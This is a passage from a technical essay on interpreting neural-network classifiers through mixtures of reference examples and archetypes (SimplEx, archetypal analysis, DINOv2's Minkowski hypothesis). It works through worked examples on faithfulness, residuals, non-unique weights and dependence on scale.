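Wedenborg and colleagues conclude from several classification tasks that the archetypes are robust and "dataset-independent" and give intuitive insight into how a network transforms information from layer to layer. Since archetypes are mixtures of data points, "dataset-independent" presumably means that the same kinds of archetypes appear across datasets. If so, that is a good reason to treat them as a property of the layer rather than a chance result of one fit.

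But this would still be a claim about geometry, because a layer can have stable corners that later layers don't use. Testing whether the decision depends on an archetype would require removing or altering its share of the representation and checking whether the output changes. The abstract lists no such intervention among the findings. The later paper on the polytopal network, which has four of the same authors, describes this earlier work as probing that confirmed stable archetypes in pretrained networks.

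### What a good fit can leave out

Archetypal analysis uses far fewer reference points than SimplEx, and *k* archetypes span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Mixtures of ten archetypes in a 50-dimensional latent space can therefore vary in only nine directions, and variation in the other directions ends up in the residual.

Whether archetypes preserve a direction depends on how much the data vary along it, because the objective is based on squared distance. Suppose a latent space has two dimensions and the data lie at (−10, −1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 1). The linear head uses only the sign of the second coordinate to assign the class. The best two archetypes are (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each an equal mixture of two data points. They reproduce the data with an *R*² of 0.99. But every mixture of them has a second coordinate of zero, so all the information the head uses to assign the class is lost.

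Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, because training tends to spread the classes apart. SimplEx's residual check would also give a warning here. Each of the four points has a residual of 1 and is a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, so the check can't confirm agreement for any of them.

A more direct measure is to replace the network's representation with the mixture and measure the network's accuracy. Wedenborg and colleagues did something close to this as a step in training polytopal networks. They inserted archetypes into small pretrained classifiers and trained the archetypes before retraining the rest of each network. On three small datasets of tumour, flower and wine measurements, the classifiers stayed within four percentage points of their original accuracy with five or more archetypes. On 5,620 small images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent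 to 54 per cent with ten archetypes and to 83 per cent with 25.

Ten linear components, whose weights may be negative and need not add up to one, kept the full 93.5 per cent. So the loss on the digits came mostly from the restrictions that let a person read the weights as shares, rather than from the small number of reference points. Results with ten archetypes also varied widely between runs, so some of the fits were probably poor.

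Retraining the whole classifier raised accuracy on these digits only to 87 per cent with 25 archetypes. A larger convolutional network reached 99.4 per cent on MNIST with ten archetypes, against 99.6 without any. Networks can evidently learn to work inside a shape with few corners if training forces them to. But a post-hoc explanation with archetypes would need a network trained without this constraint to do the same, and these results don't show that it does.

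### Why early mixtures do not add up to the decision

The weights of a mixture carry over to the logits only at the last latent representation, because the layers after any earlier representation are non-linear.

Suppose an early layer produces a single number *h*, and later layers compute the logit for "9" as ReLU(*h*) + ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logit is then the absolute value of *h*. Two archetypes at −3 and 3 both have a logit of 3, so both look like strong nines. An image that is half of each lies at 0 and has a logit of 0, so the network has no evidence for a 9. Someone who averaged the archetypes' logits would expect 3 and wrongly conclude that the network is confident.

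A ReLU network is linear within any region of the latent space where the same units stay active. If an image and all its archetypes fell in one such region, the weights that mix the archetypes into the image would still hold in later layers. But archetypes are the most extreme points of a layer, so they are perhaps the least likely to share a region.

Running an archetype through the remaining layers still shows which class the network assigns to it, but not what the archetype contributed to the decision on a particular image. A mixture of archetypes from an early layer is best read as a description of what the network has computed up to that layer.

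Wedenborg and colleagues tested how such mixtures affect the output of their polytopal network. In a convolutional version, they removed the archetype with the largest weight, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one and ran the rest of the network. This changed more predictions than removing an archetype at random.

The result shows that the output depends on the mixture, which is expected because the network passes on nothing else. It is weaker evidence that the size of a weight measures an archetype's importance. If an image has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two of 25 archetypes and zero on the others, removing an archetype at random changes nothing in 23 out of 25 cases. Removing the largest weight also shifts the representation further, and a large shift in almost any direction will change more predictions than a small one. A fairer comparison would match the size of the shifts.

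The same test on an unmodified network would also require adding the residual back after removing an archetype. Otherwise, replacing the network's representation with the mixture would discard the residual, which could change the prediction even if no archetype were removed.

In their larger image models, Wedenborg and colleagues put the archetypes directly before a linear classifier. The network, ConvNeXt-T, produces one latent vector for each position in a coarse grid over the image. The model turns each vector into a mixture of archetypes, averages the mixtures and computes the class scores from the average. The score for a class is exactly the sum of the archetypes' scores for that class, each multiplied by the archetype's average weight in the image, plus a constant. In a photograph of a snake, most positions were close to an archetype whose training images showed a small snake in a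 scene. The positions on the head were mainly close to another archetype, whose images showed the scales of a hognose snake.

This splits the actual score into parts and gives each part a location in the image. With 128 archetypes, it reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 81.2 to 78.6 per cent. But it explains only the final step, so we still do not know how the earlier layers came to place the head near the hognose archetype.

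### Showing an archetype to a person

An archetype in a latent space is a list of numbers, so to make it meaningful, an explanation has to show something in its place, usually real examples. Wedenborg and colleagues illustrate each archetype in one model with the two training images nearest to it. For a network trained to reconstruct pictures of clothing, they use three archetypes and show the four training images with the largest weight on each. These are images of tops, trousers and shoes.

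Ranking images by their weight on an archetype can give a different order from ranking them by their distance to it. Archetypes only approximate the hull of the data, so some cases lie outside the shape the archetypes span. If the archetypes are at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the closest mixture to a case at (9, 0) is (4, 0). The case gets a weight of 100 per cent on that archetype, even though it lies 5 units away. It would therefore rank at the top by weight but near the bottom by distance.

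Since an archetype is itself a mixture of data points, an explanation could also show those points with their weights. This works best when there are few points. *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (2014) describes archetypes as mixtures of just a few data points and uses the method to visualise large image collections. Archetypoid analysis instead allows only real cases as extremes, so a user can inspect every reference point. However, the search is harder because it has to choose whole cases instead of adjusting weights smoothly. The method may also fit the data worse, since it excludes every archetype that lies between cases.

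The example with four data points shows what can go wrong when an archetype has no real case nearby. The archetype at (−10, 0) is equally far from (−10, −1) and (−10, 1), which the network assigns to opposite classes. Showing either image alone suggests a class that the archetype doesn't have. Showing both is more honest, but a viewer might well conclude that the explanation is broken.

Even in milder cases, someone who sees "60 per cent" beside a photograph will take it to mean 60 per cent of that photograph. The possible error is easy to bound. Let *r* be the residual of the mixture, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ the weights, and *d*₁ to *d*ₖ the distances from the archetypes to the images shown in their place. By the triangle inequality, a mixture of the shown images with the same weights lies no further from the network's representation than

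*r* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ.

With a residual of 0.1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and images 0.5 and 1 away from their archetypes, this comes to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. At the last layer, if the nearest decision boundary is more than 0.8 away, the mixture of the shown images gets the same class as the input. Otherwise, the images may illustrate a different decision from the one the network made. Displaying these distances next to the images would take almost no extra work.

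A *decoder*, a network that learns to turn latent vectors back into inputs, can generate an image of the archetype itself, so no nearby real case is needed. But a classifier has no decoder, so someone must train one separately. If there are no real cases near the archetype, the image can't be checked against them, and its details may come from the decoder's biases.

### When straight lines do not fit the data

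Archetypal analysis mixes cases along straight lines, but many kinds of data do not follow straight lines. For example, averaging an image of a 4 and an image of a 9 pixel by pixel produces a blurred overlay of both, which is not a digit anyone would write.

Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the problem with artificial data in *Deep Archetypal Analysis*. They generated 10,000 points as noisy mixtures of three archetypes in eight dimensions, and ordinary archetypal analysis recovered the three almost exactly. They then applied an exponential function to one dimension. This preserves the order of the values, so it should not change which cases are extreme, but it bends the flat triangle of data into a curved surface. Ordinary archetypal analysis no longer found the true archetypes and needed at least five to fit about as well as before. The extra ones helped approximate the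 curve but were not meaningful extremes.

Keller and colleagues' method learns a latent space in which straight-line mixing does work. An encoder network turns each input into mixture weights, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the resulting mixture. Because a learned space has no fixed frame of reference, they place the archetypes at the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in any number of dimensions. A penalty keeps the encoded data spread out to those corners. On the curved data, the method recovered the three archetypes when the number was set to three. A user can also choose the weights and decode the mixture, which is how Keller and colleagues generated new faces from 35 archetypes learned from photographs of celebrities.

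At about the same time, van Dijk, Tong and colleagues developed AAnet (*Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, 2019), which also learns the latent space and the archetypes together. It uses an ordinary autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input) and adds penalties that push the latent representation towards convex combinations.

This flexibility creates a new difficulty, because many latent spaces can fit the same data. Keller and colleagues therefore guide the choice with side information, such as a measured property of each case. Using two different chemical properties, they obtained different archetypes for the same molecules. *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* (2020), whose applications include emotions in faces, also concludes that side information is necessary. A chemist exploring molecules benefits from being able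 to choose the property. But an explanation of an existing classifier should depend on that classifier, and these archetypes depend on another network and on what its designer wanted to know.

Diepeveen and Needell (2026), in *Riemannian Archetypal Analysis*, object that these methods treat the latent space as flat without any guarantee that distances or straight lines in it mean anything for the data. They use Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to define the paths along which cases mix. Their method learns an invertible map *φ* that straightens out the data. It mixes the archetypes *v*₁ to *v*ₖ in the straightened space and maps the result back:

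*φ*⁻¹(*g*₁*φ*(*v*₁) + … + *g*ₖ*φ*(*v*ₖ)).

The weights *g* are again non-negative and add up to one, but the mixtures now follow curves that stay where data are common.

The weights need careful interpretation, however, because they refer to distances in the straightened space. Suppose, in one dimension, that *φ* is the base-2 logarithm and the archetypes are 1 and 16, whose logarithms are 0 and 4. A case at 4 has a logarithm of 2, halfway between them, so its weights are 50 per cent each, even though it is 3 away from the first archetype and 12 from the second. Diepeveen and Needell correct for this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the straightened to the ordinary length of the path to its archetype, then rescaling. Here the ratios are 2/3 and 2/12, so the corrected weights are 80 and 20 per cent.

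The paper tests the method on artificial data and MNIST, and reports sensible paths between digits and useful noise removal. It describes its way of learning the geometry as reasonable but generally suboptimal, so this is an early version of the idea. In some cases, several sets of weights fit equally well, and the user needs a further rule to choose between them.

At a trained network's last layer, a curved mixture could fit the data better than a straight-line one and still explain the logits worse, because the head is linear. Suppose the head doubles the number in the logarithm example, so the archetypes have logits of 2 and 32 and the case at 4 has a logit of 8. The curved weights of 50 and 50 per cent would give an average logit of 17, while the straight-line weights of 80 and 20 per cent give exactly 8. The corrected weights equal the straight-line ones in one dimension, but they generally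 do not along curved paths in higher dimensions. Earlier layers have no such trade-off between fitting the data and explaining the logits, because even straight-line weights do not reproduce the logits there.

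## What can a decomposition reveal about how a model decides?

A decomposition gives the user a set of weights and a residual, whether the reference points are earlier patients or fitted archetypes. At the last layer, where the head is linear, some conclusions follow from these numbers with certainty, but others that seem just as natural do not follow at all.

### Reading the weights

Suppose the residual for a new digit image is small enough to guarantee that the mixture and the network agree on the class. If all the weight lies on images that the network classifies as 9s, the network must also classify the new image as a 9. The logit for "9" is the largest for each of those images, so it is also the largest in the weighted average of their logits. Geometrically, a linear head gives each class a convex region of latent space, so a mixture of points from one region stays in that region.

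This conclusion depends on the network's predictions for the corpus images, which may differ from their true labels. It also doesn't show what the images have in common. The decomposition of a smudged 4 could put all its weight on supposed nines because they share the smudge. Networks built on prototypes can have the same problem.

A network can choose one class even when most of the weight in the decomposition lies on another. Suppose 80 per cent of the weight is on an image where "9" beats "4" by one logit, and 20 per cent is on an image where "4" beats "9" by six. The mixture's margin for "9" is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the network outputs "4". A user has to multiply each weight by its image's margin before comparing the images' contributions.

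When the weight is split between two classes, the decision is often close, but not always. If half the weight is on a 9 with a margin of ten logits and half is on a 4 with a margin of one, the mixture favours "9" by 4.5 logits, or odds of about 90 to 1. The predicted class can even be one that is missing from the mixture. Suppose one image has logits of 3, 0 and 2 for "4", "9" and "7", and another has 0, 3 and 2. The network classifies the first as a 4 and the second as a 9, but their average is 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so for an equal mixture the network predicts a 7. The logits are therefore still needed to measure how close a decision is, while the split shows the known cases on either side.

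Weight on cases that the model gets wrong is different because it brings in information from outside the network about what actually happened to those patients. It supports the inference that the network has made errors in this part of the latent space and may be making another. This inference concerns the model's reliability, and its strength depends on whether errors cluster.

If the residual is large and the corpus represents the training data well, the network is probably extrapolating, and Crabbé and colleagues advise doctors to be more sceptical of its prediction. If the corpus is twenty patients a doctor picked from memory, the residual may be large only because none of them resembles the new patient. A small residual does not guarantee that the input is ordinary, since the earlier layers can place a very strange input among ordinary ones.

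### An American model and British patients

Hospitals often use risk models developed elsewhere. These models can fail because the new patients differ from the original ones, or because rules that held at the old site do not hold at the new one. Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on both problems, using a network trained on American records to predict prostate cancer deaths. The new patients came from a British programme and were generally older and at earlier clinical stages.

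Crabbé and colleagues tested whether residuals identify unfamiliar patients by mixing 100 British patients with 100 Americans and decomposing all 200 with an American corpus. They sorted the patients by residual, largest first, and counted how quickly the British ones appeared. A perfect ordering would put all the British patients in the first 100 places, and a random one about half. Over ten runs, SimplEx found the British patients more reliably than the two nearest-neighbour baselines did. Its ordering was still imperfect, which the researchers attribute to Americans who resemble British patients.

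So the difference between the populations does appear in the latent space. It is less clear whether a doctor needs the latent space to notice it, because no baseline used the patients' own records. The British patients had higher levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Their listed range was 8 to 21, compared with 5 to 11 for the Americans. Sorting by PSA alone might have identified many of the British patients.

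Some records were also inconsistent. A tumour's grade should follow from two scores that a pathologist assigns, but for some patients it did not, because recording conventions differed and missing values had been filled in. A residual therefore doesn't show whether a patient is unusual or was recorded unusually. Because of these inconsistencies, Crabbé and colleagues warn against any medical use of their models.

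Crabbé and colleagues repeated the test with a digit classifier, using a corpus of 1,000 digits and a test set of 100 new digits and 100 handwritten letters. The letters stood out in latent space, but SimplEx was no better at finding them than the baselines. SimplEx did best again on artificial time series, where the unfamiliar series oscillated because they had reversed one sign in the formula that generated them. Distance from familiar cases seems to be a useful warning in all three settings, but measuring it doesn't always require a fitted mixture.

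Residuals can show only that patients have different characteristics. They do not use outcomes, so two hospitals with identical patients but different death rates would have identical residuals. Detecting that a rule no longer holds at a new site requires outcomes from that site.

Crabbé and colleagues illustrate this with an American and a British doctor, who each have a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country with known outcomes. Both examine two British patients whom the network misclassified. For the first patient, both corpora give a mixture consisting mostly of patients the network also misclassified, so both doctors have reason to doubt the prediction. For the second, the American mixture contains only very similar patients whom the network classified correctly, while the British mixture gives the most weight to a patient it misclassified. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that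 only the British corpus really matters for a British patient, and that the British doctor could have anticipated both errors.

The argument for using local cases is sound, but two patients are weak evidence that such warnings work. Suppose the network errs on 15 per cent of corpus patients, about its error rate on American test patients. Five patients drawn at random would then include at least one error 56 per cent of the time, so many correct predictions would also come with a warning. Crabbé and colleagues do not report how often that happens. A doctor would need to know how much more often the warning appears when the prediction is wrong than when it is right.

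The case of the conflicting mixtures is also not evidence about how the network decides. The network computed the same latent representation and logits for this patient for both doctors. The difference was in the outcomes of the reference patients around that point.

### Do networks mix archetypes themselves?

In SimplEx, the person explaining the network mixes the examples. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vision transformers also mix archetypes themselves as they run. If so, some decompositions could describe a step of the computation as well as a representation's position.

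They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images and that researchers use for many visual tasks. It represents each of an image's 256 patches by a vector of 768 numbers, called a *token*. Five more tokens serve the image as a whole. In each layer, several *attention heads* pass information between tokens. A head computes a value vector *v* from every token. To update one token, it scores how relevant each token is to it, turns the scores into weights *α* with a softmax, and outputs

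*y* = *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*v*ₘ.

Because of the softmax, each attention head's output is always a convex combination of the value vectors, which follows from the design and needs no experiment to confirm. Each head has its own weights, and the layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results.

The *Minkowski sum* of several sets is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each. If one head's outputs lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and another's lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4), the Minkowski sum of the two segments is a square with sides of 4. The point (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0), three quarters of the way along the first segment, and (0, 1), one quarter of the way along the second.

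Fel and colleagues generalise this into the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, which proposes that a layer's archetypes fall into separate groups and that each token's representation is a sum of convex combinations, one from each of only a few groups. For example, the representation of a patch might combine "rabbit" from a group of animals, "brown" from a group of colours and "fluffy" from a group of textures. The idea has a precedent in the work of Peter Gärdenfors, who models human concepts as convex regions in spaces with dimensions such as colour or weight.

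A sum of mixes needs far fewer archetypes than a single mix that covers the same region. Five groups of four use 20 archetypes, but their Minkowski sum can have as many as 4⁵ = 1,024 corners, and a single mix would need an archetype for each corner.

The hypothesis would also change what a residual means. A corpus at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) can't reproduce a case at (3, 3), even though that case lies well inside the square. If one coordinate stands for the animal and the other for its colour, both the animal and the colour are familiar, and only their combination is missing from the corpus. A large residual would then be a poor sign that an input is new to the network.

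However, the mathematical argument does not fully establish shared archetypes. The proof treats a head's value vectors as a fixed set, but DINOv2 computes them separately for each image, so a head mixes information from parts of the same image, not from training examples. The proof also covers only attention and affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), while each layer also contains a non-linear feedforward module that may not preserve the structure.

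DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect shared archetypes. It scores whole images and masked patches against two sets of 128,000 prototypes, which Fel and colleagues think favours representations that are mixtures of prototypes. Whether the trained network has such representations has to be tested.

### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues examined last-layer tokens from ImageNet photographs and call their results preliminary. They first compared straight lines between tokens with paths that moved through neighbouring tokens. The straight lines quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while the paths through neighbours stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues interpret the bends in these paths as a sign of several mixes changing step by step.

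This result gives little specific support to the hypothesis. Paths through real tokens will stay near real tokens whatever the geometry. Also, a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result is consistent with the hypothesis if different tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows, or if tokens fill the sum unevenly. But a curved surface with no archetypes would produce the same result.

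They also compared archetypal analysis with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each token as a weighted sum of a few of them. Theirs had 32,000 directions and used eight per token. Archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens with less error using only ten archetypes per image, even though its constraints are much tighter.

The comparison is uneven, though, if "per image" means that the archetypes were fitted to each photograph separately, because the same dictionary was used for every photograph. Fel and colleagues also found that the tokens of one image vary in only a few directions, so any method that can adapt about nine directions to each image might do well. They also point out that archetypal analysis is the special case with a single group, so its success is evidence for one mix but doesn't show whether there are several.

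The evidence for several groups is that distinct clusters appeared in the archetype weights when Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes by which ones tend to be active together. Sorting tends to make clusters visible, so applying the same procedure to shuffled weights would be a useful check. According to the theory, the groups come from attention heads, but Fel and colleagues leave matching the clusters to heads for future work. All the evidence is observational and comes from one model, and they do not claim to have identified causes.

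### Recovering the separate mixes

Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's representations are not enough to recover the groups. Fel and colleagues prove that different sets of parts can have the same Minkowski sum. For example, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, and splitting the horizontal segment into two shorter ones, in any proportion, gives the same rectangle.

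That ambiguity looks harmless, but others would change the explanation. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. One analyst could report three properties that each vary between two extremes, and another could report two properties with three extremes each. Both descriptions would fit every point in the hexagon exactly, and more data from that layer could not show which is correct.

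Fel and colleagues suggest that the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers may make it possible to separate the parts, because they contain information that is not visible in the final sum. The proposal is reasonable, since the network actually uses the attention weights, but Fel and colleagues have not yet shown that it works.

### When a heatmap suggests the wrong reason

Explanations of image models often highlight where a concept or archetype is active in a picture, and viewers naturally assume the model relied on that area. Fel and colleagues found a clear counterexample using the sparse autoencoder, treating each of its 32,000 directions as a concept. They put a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, which let them score a concept's importance for a class by multiplying its average strength by how well its direction aligns with the classifier's weights for that class.

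For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. A heatmap of such an "Elsewhere" concept highlights the background, which makes it look as if the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

To find out what the concept depends on, Fel and colleagues ran the model 8,000 times per explanation, hiding random parts of the image each time, and recorded how active the concept remained. For each location, they averaged the concept's activity over the runs in which that location was visible. The animal mattered most, and the concept disappeared when the animal was hidden. They interpret the concept as "not the object, but the object exists".

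Attention makes this possible by carrying information about the animal to patches that do not show it. The classifier averages over the patches, so evidence counts wherever it ends up. Fel and colleagues suggest this also helps when something hides part of the object. They show the pattern in selected classes and do not report how often it occurs, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the assumption that a concept describes the place where it is active.

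*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) also warns that, in vision transformers, showing the images or patches that most activate a feature may fail to explain it when the feature is not confined to one place. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) decomposes representations into named concepts. In convolutional networks, the concept heatmaps highlighted the matching parts of objects. In a vision transformer, the decomposition still reconstructed the representation well, but the heatmap of "cold blooded" for a crocodile highlighted the surrounding rock and water. That could mean that the model relies on the background, that the concept works like an "Elsewhere" concept, or that the name is wrong. The heatmap looks the same in each case, so distinguishing them requires altering the image.

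Archetype maps need the same caution. For the snake photograph in Wedenborg and colleagues' paper, the map shows where the hognose archetype's share of the score comes from, but the value at each position on the snake's head also depends on a wider area of the image.

### A position or a reason

The head computes the logits from a case's position alone, so the mixture describing that position is not the reason for the decision. The British patient with the conflicting mixtures had one position and two descriptions of it, and the network used neither description. Both mixtures can correctly place him between the patients they list, but the model did not make its decision because he resembles either set of patients.

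A faithful explanation must give a reason that the decision depends on, so changing that reason should be able to change the decision. Attention weights are better candidates than corpus weights because the network computes with them, but they apply to parts of one image and don't measure resemblance to other cases. For the patient, a better candidate is a feature such as his PSA level. A mixture can help the doctor find this feature, for instance if all the patients with large weights have a high PSA. The doctor can then lower the value in his record and run the network again. If the prediction changes, the network was relying on his PSA level. If it doesn't, he still shares a high PSA with his neighbours, but it didn't decide the prediction on its own.

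## Are the weights fixed by the model or by the person explaining it?

The British patient had two conflicting mixtures because two doctors compared him with different people. But even with the same patient, network and corpus, many sets of weights may fit equally well. The person explaining the decision, or their software, then has to pick one.

### Several mixtures for one position

In the three-point example, the case at (2, 1) was half of (4, 0) and a quarter each of (0, 4) and (0, 0). A fourth reference point at (2, 2) makes another description possible.

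| Reference point | Logits | One mixture | Another mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 4) | 0 and 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Logits of the mixture | | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

Both mixtures equal (2, 1) exactly, so both have a residual of zero and reproduce the network's logits, and nothing in the network makes one a better description than the other. But a reader would draw different conclusions from them. One puts a quarter of the weight on a case that the network confidently assigns to the second class, which looks like evidence against the decision. The other leaves that case out and puts half the weight on a case where the two classes tie.

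Any blend of the two mixtures fits equally well, so there are infinitely many solutions. SimplEx produces its weights with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so it would return a mixture of all four points. The exact weights depend on the starting numbers, the step size and when the search stops. If the user asks for only three examples, the penalty on small weights will remove either (0, 4) or (2, 2), whichever has less weight during the search. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures are not always unique and attribute this to redundancy in the corpus. Here, (2, 2) is redundant because it lies halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4) and so does not enlarge the hull.

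The network and the corpus still restrict the weights. Across all exact mixtures, the weight of (4, 0) lies between 0.25 and 0.5, that of (0, 4) between 0 and 0.25, and that of (2, 2) between 0 and 0.5. The weight of (0, 0) is always 0.25. Standard optimisation software can compute these ranges, and showing them would let a user see which weights to take seriously.

Archetypal analysis can have the same problem, even though it looks for extreme points and (2, 2) is not one. Suppose the four archetypes are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4). None of them is a mixture of the others, yet the centre, (2, 2), is an equal mixture of (0, 0) and (4, 4), and also of (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the logits again equal the coordinates, the first mixture combines two undecided cases, and the second combines two confident cases from opposite classes.

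Alcacer and colleagues give the same kind of example and note that the choice of optimiser often determines which archetypes describe the point in the middle. They recommend adding a constraint on the weights when consistency matters. They cite a theorem that gives conditions for a unique solution, but it excludes only solutions that recombine all the archetypes at once. If the data are the four corners and the centre, the conditions hold but the weights of the centre are still undetermined.

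### When only one set of weights fits

The weights are unique for every point in the hull if the reference points are *affinely independent*. This means that

*λ*₁*h*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*h*ₙ = 0 and *λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ = 0

can both hold only if every *λ* is zero. To prove uniqueness, Crabbé and colleagues assume that two sets of weights give the same point and subtract one set from the other. The differences add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and the reference points weighted by these differences also add up to zero. By affine independence, every difference must be zero, so the two sets are the same.

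The corners of the square fail the condition because (0, 0) − (4, 0) + (4, 4) − (0, 4) = 0 and the coefficients 1, −1, 1 and −1 add up to zero. Adding any multiple of these coefficients to a mixture's weights leaves its position unchanged. If each corner has weight 1/4, the largest multiple we can add without making a weight negative is 1/4, which gives weights of 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0 and leaves only the two ends of one diagonal. The same argument works for any reference points that are not affinely independent, so if a mixture gives all of them positive weight, other weights give the same position.

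A *d*-dimensional space can contain at most *d* + 1 affinely independent points. Subtracting one of the points from the others gives vectors that must be linearly independent, and there can be at most *d* of those. The limit is three points in a plane and 51 in a 50-dimensional latent space.

SimplEx's experiments went well beyond this limit. Both classifiers had 50 latent dimensions, and the corpora contained 100 patients and 1,000 digits. For a case in the interior of the hull, the weights must satisfy 50 equations to match its position and one more to sum to one. They can therefore vary in at least 49 independent directions with 100 patients, and at least 949 with 1,000 digits, without changing the fit.

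Limiting the mixture to five examples makes exact ties unlikely, because mixtures of five points fill a very small part of such a space. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five patients out of 100, and many of them may fit almost equally well. The penalty that enforces the limit also makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the search may not find the best five.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest building a corpus with unique weights by adding an example only if it is not an affine combination of those already included. Unless some of the first 51 examples happen to be affine combinations of the others, all 51 will pass and every later one will fail, so the order in which examples are considered determines the corpus. A corpus this small will usually also leave larger residuals.

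For a case outside the hull, the weights are unique if no reference points line up by coincidence. The closest mixture lies on a face of the hull, such as an edge or a corner, and only reference points on that face can have any weight, because any other point would move the mixture off the face. In 50 dimensions, the face has at most 50 corners and they are affinely independent, so only one set of weights gives that mixture. For example, with the original three points, the closest mixture to (6, 3) is (3.5, 0.5), which can only be made from 0.875 of (4, 0) plus 0.125 of (0, 4).

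Adding (2, 2) creates a coincidence of this kind, because it lies on the same edge. The mixture is then also 0.75 of (4, 0) plus 0.25 of (2, 2). Such coincidences may be common in real networks. Both of SimplEx's classifiers compute the latent representation with a final ReLU, which can set some of its numbers to exactly zero and leaves none negative. All corpus examples with a zero in the same place therefore lie on one flat side of the hull, and there may be far more than 50 such examples.

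Even unique weights can change greatly when the case moves slightly. Raising two opposite corners of the square slightly into a third dimension gives the points (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0.1), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0.1). These are affinely independent, so at most one mixture of them fits any case. The case at (2, 2, 0) is half the first point and half the third, while the case at (2, 2, 0.1) is half the second and half the fourth. Moving the case by a fortieth of the square's width therefore shifts all the weight to the other two examples, though the logits may hardly change.

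Archetypal analysis usually uses few archetypes in many dimensions, which keeps it below the limit. Wedenborg and colleagues prove that the weights in their polytopal network are unique and change continuously with the case if the archetypes are linearly independent. Linear independence allows at most *d* archetypes in *d* dimensions, one fewer than affine independence allows. Their ImageNet models use up to 200 archetypes in 256 dimensions, so they can meet this condition.

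These models also fix the weights, because the classifier uses the mixture. A small trained component estimates the weights, so they may not give the closest fit.

### The choice of scale

If the residual is not zero, the weights also depend on the units used to measure distance in the latent space. With two reference points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the mixtures lie on the diagonal between them. The mixture closest to a case at (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so (1, 1) has a weight of 0.5.

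Doubling the first latent coordinate and halving the weight that the linear head gives it leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant doubles the coordinate, because ReLU(2*z*) = 2 ReLU(*z*). This moves the second reference point to (2, 1) and the case to (2, 0). The closest mixture is then (1.6, 0.8), and the weight of the second reference point rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

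The change can even affect whether the mixture agrees with the network. Suppose the network assigns the first class when the first coordinate is above 0.7, a threshold that becomes 1.4 after the doubling. The case is in the first class both times. The original mixture has a first coordinate of 0.5 and falls into the second class, while the new one has 1.6 and falls into the first. A user who checked for agreement would reject the explanation for one network and accept it for the other, although both networks give the same output for every input.

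Exact decompositions don't have this problem because stretching the space moves the case and the reference points in the same way. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Doubling the first coordinate turns it into (1, 0.5), which is still an equal mixture of (2, 1) and (0, 0). Any linear map, including the linear head, leaves the weights of an exact mixture unchanged. So if the residual is zero and the reference points are affinely independent, the weights depend only on the network and the choice of layer and reference points. If the residual is not zero, the closest mixture also depends on the scale.

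Shifting all the data or stretching every coordinate equally does not change the weights in archetypal analysis. However, the example shows that stretching a single coordinate can change them when the fit is not exact. Alcacer and colleagues list invariance of the weights to affine transformations and scaling as a property of the method, but this does not hold in general.

One remedy is to standardise each latent coordinate by dividing it by its spread across a set of cases, which cancels out the doubling. But someone has to choose the set, and American and British patients may give different spreads. Another remedy is to measure distance in the logits, which are the same for both versions of the network. But for the cancer network this reduces 50 dimensions to two, so no more than three patients could have unique weights.

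### The corpus, the number of archetypes and the starting point

The choice of reference points usually has a larger effect than the scale. In SimplEx, the user chooses them, and Crabbé and colleagues leave to future work a rigorous way of selecting the best corpus for a given model.

A weight also depends on which other cases are in the corpus, so it isn't a fixed measure of how much a patient resembles Bill. If the corpus contained a second patient with the same latent representation as Bill, any split of Bill's 66 per cent between the two would fit equally well. If a hospital's corpus has many similar patients, each could therefore get a small weight, while a single unusual patient keeps a large one. Adding up the weights of near-identical patients would make the explanation less arbitrary.

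Crabbé and colleagues found that SimplEx's *R*² was more consistent across runs than that of the neighbour baselines, but a method can fit equally well every time and still give different weights. Their experiment could not have compared weights across runs, because each run used a new corpus.

In archetypal analysis, the person explaining the model chooses how many archetypes to fit instead of choosing a corpus. A common rule is to plot the error against the number of archetypes and stop at the bend in the curve, where adding more reduces the error only slightly. Van Dijk and colleagues use this rule for AAnet, but Alcacer and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the number.

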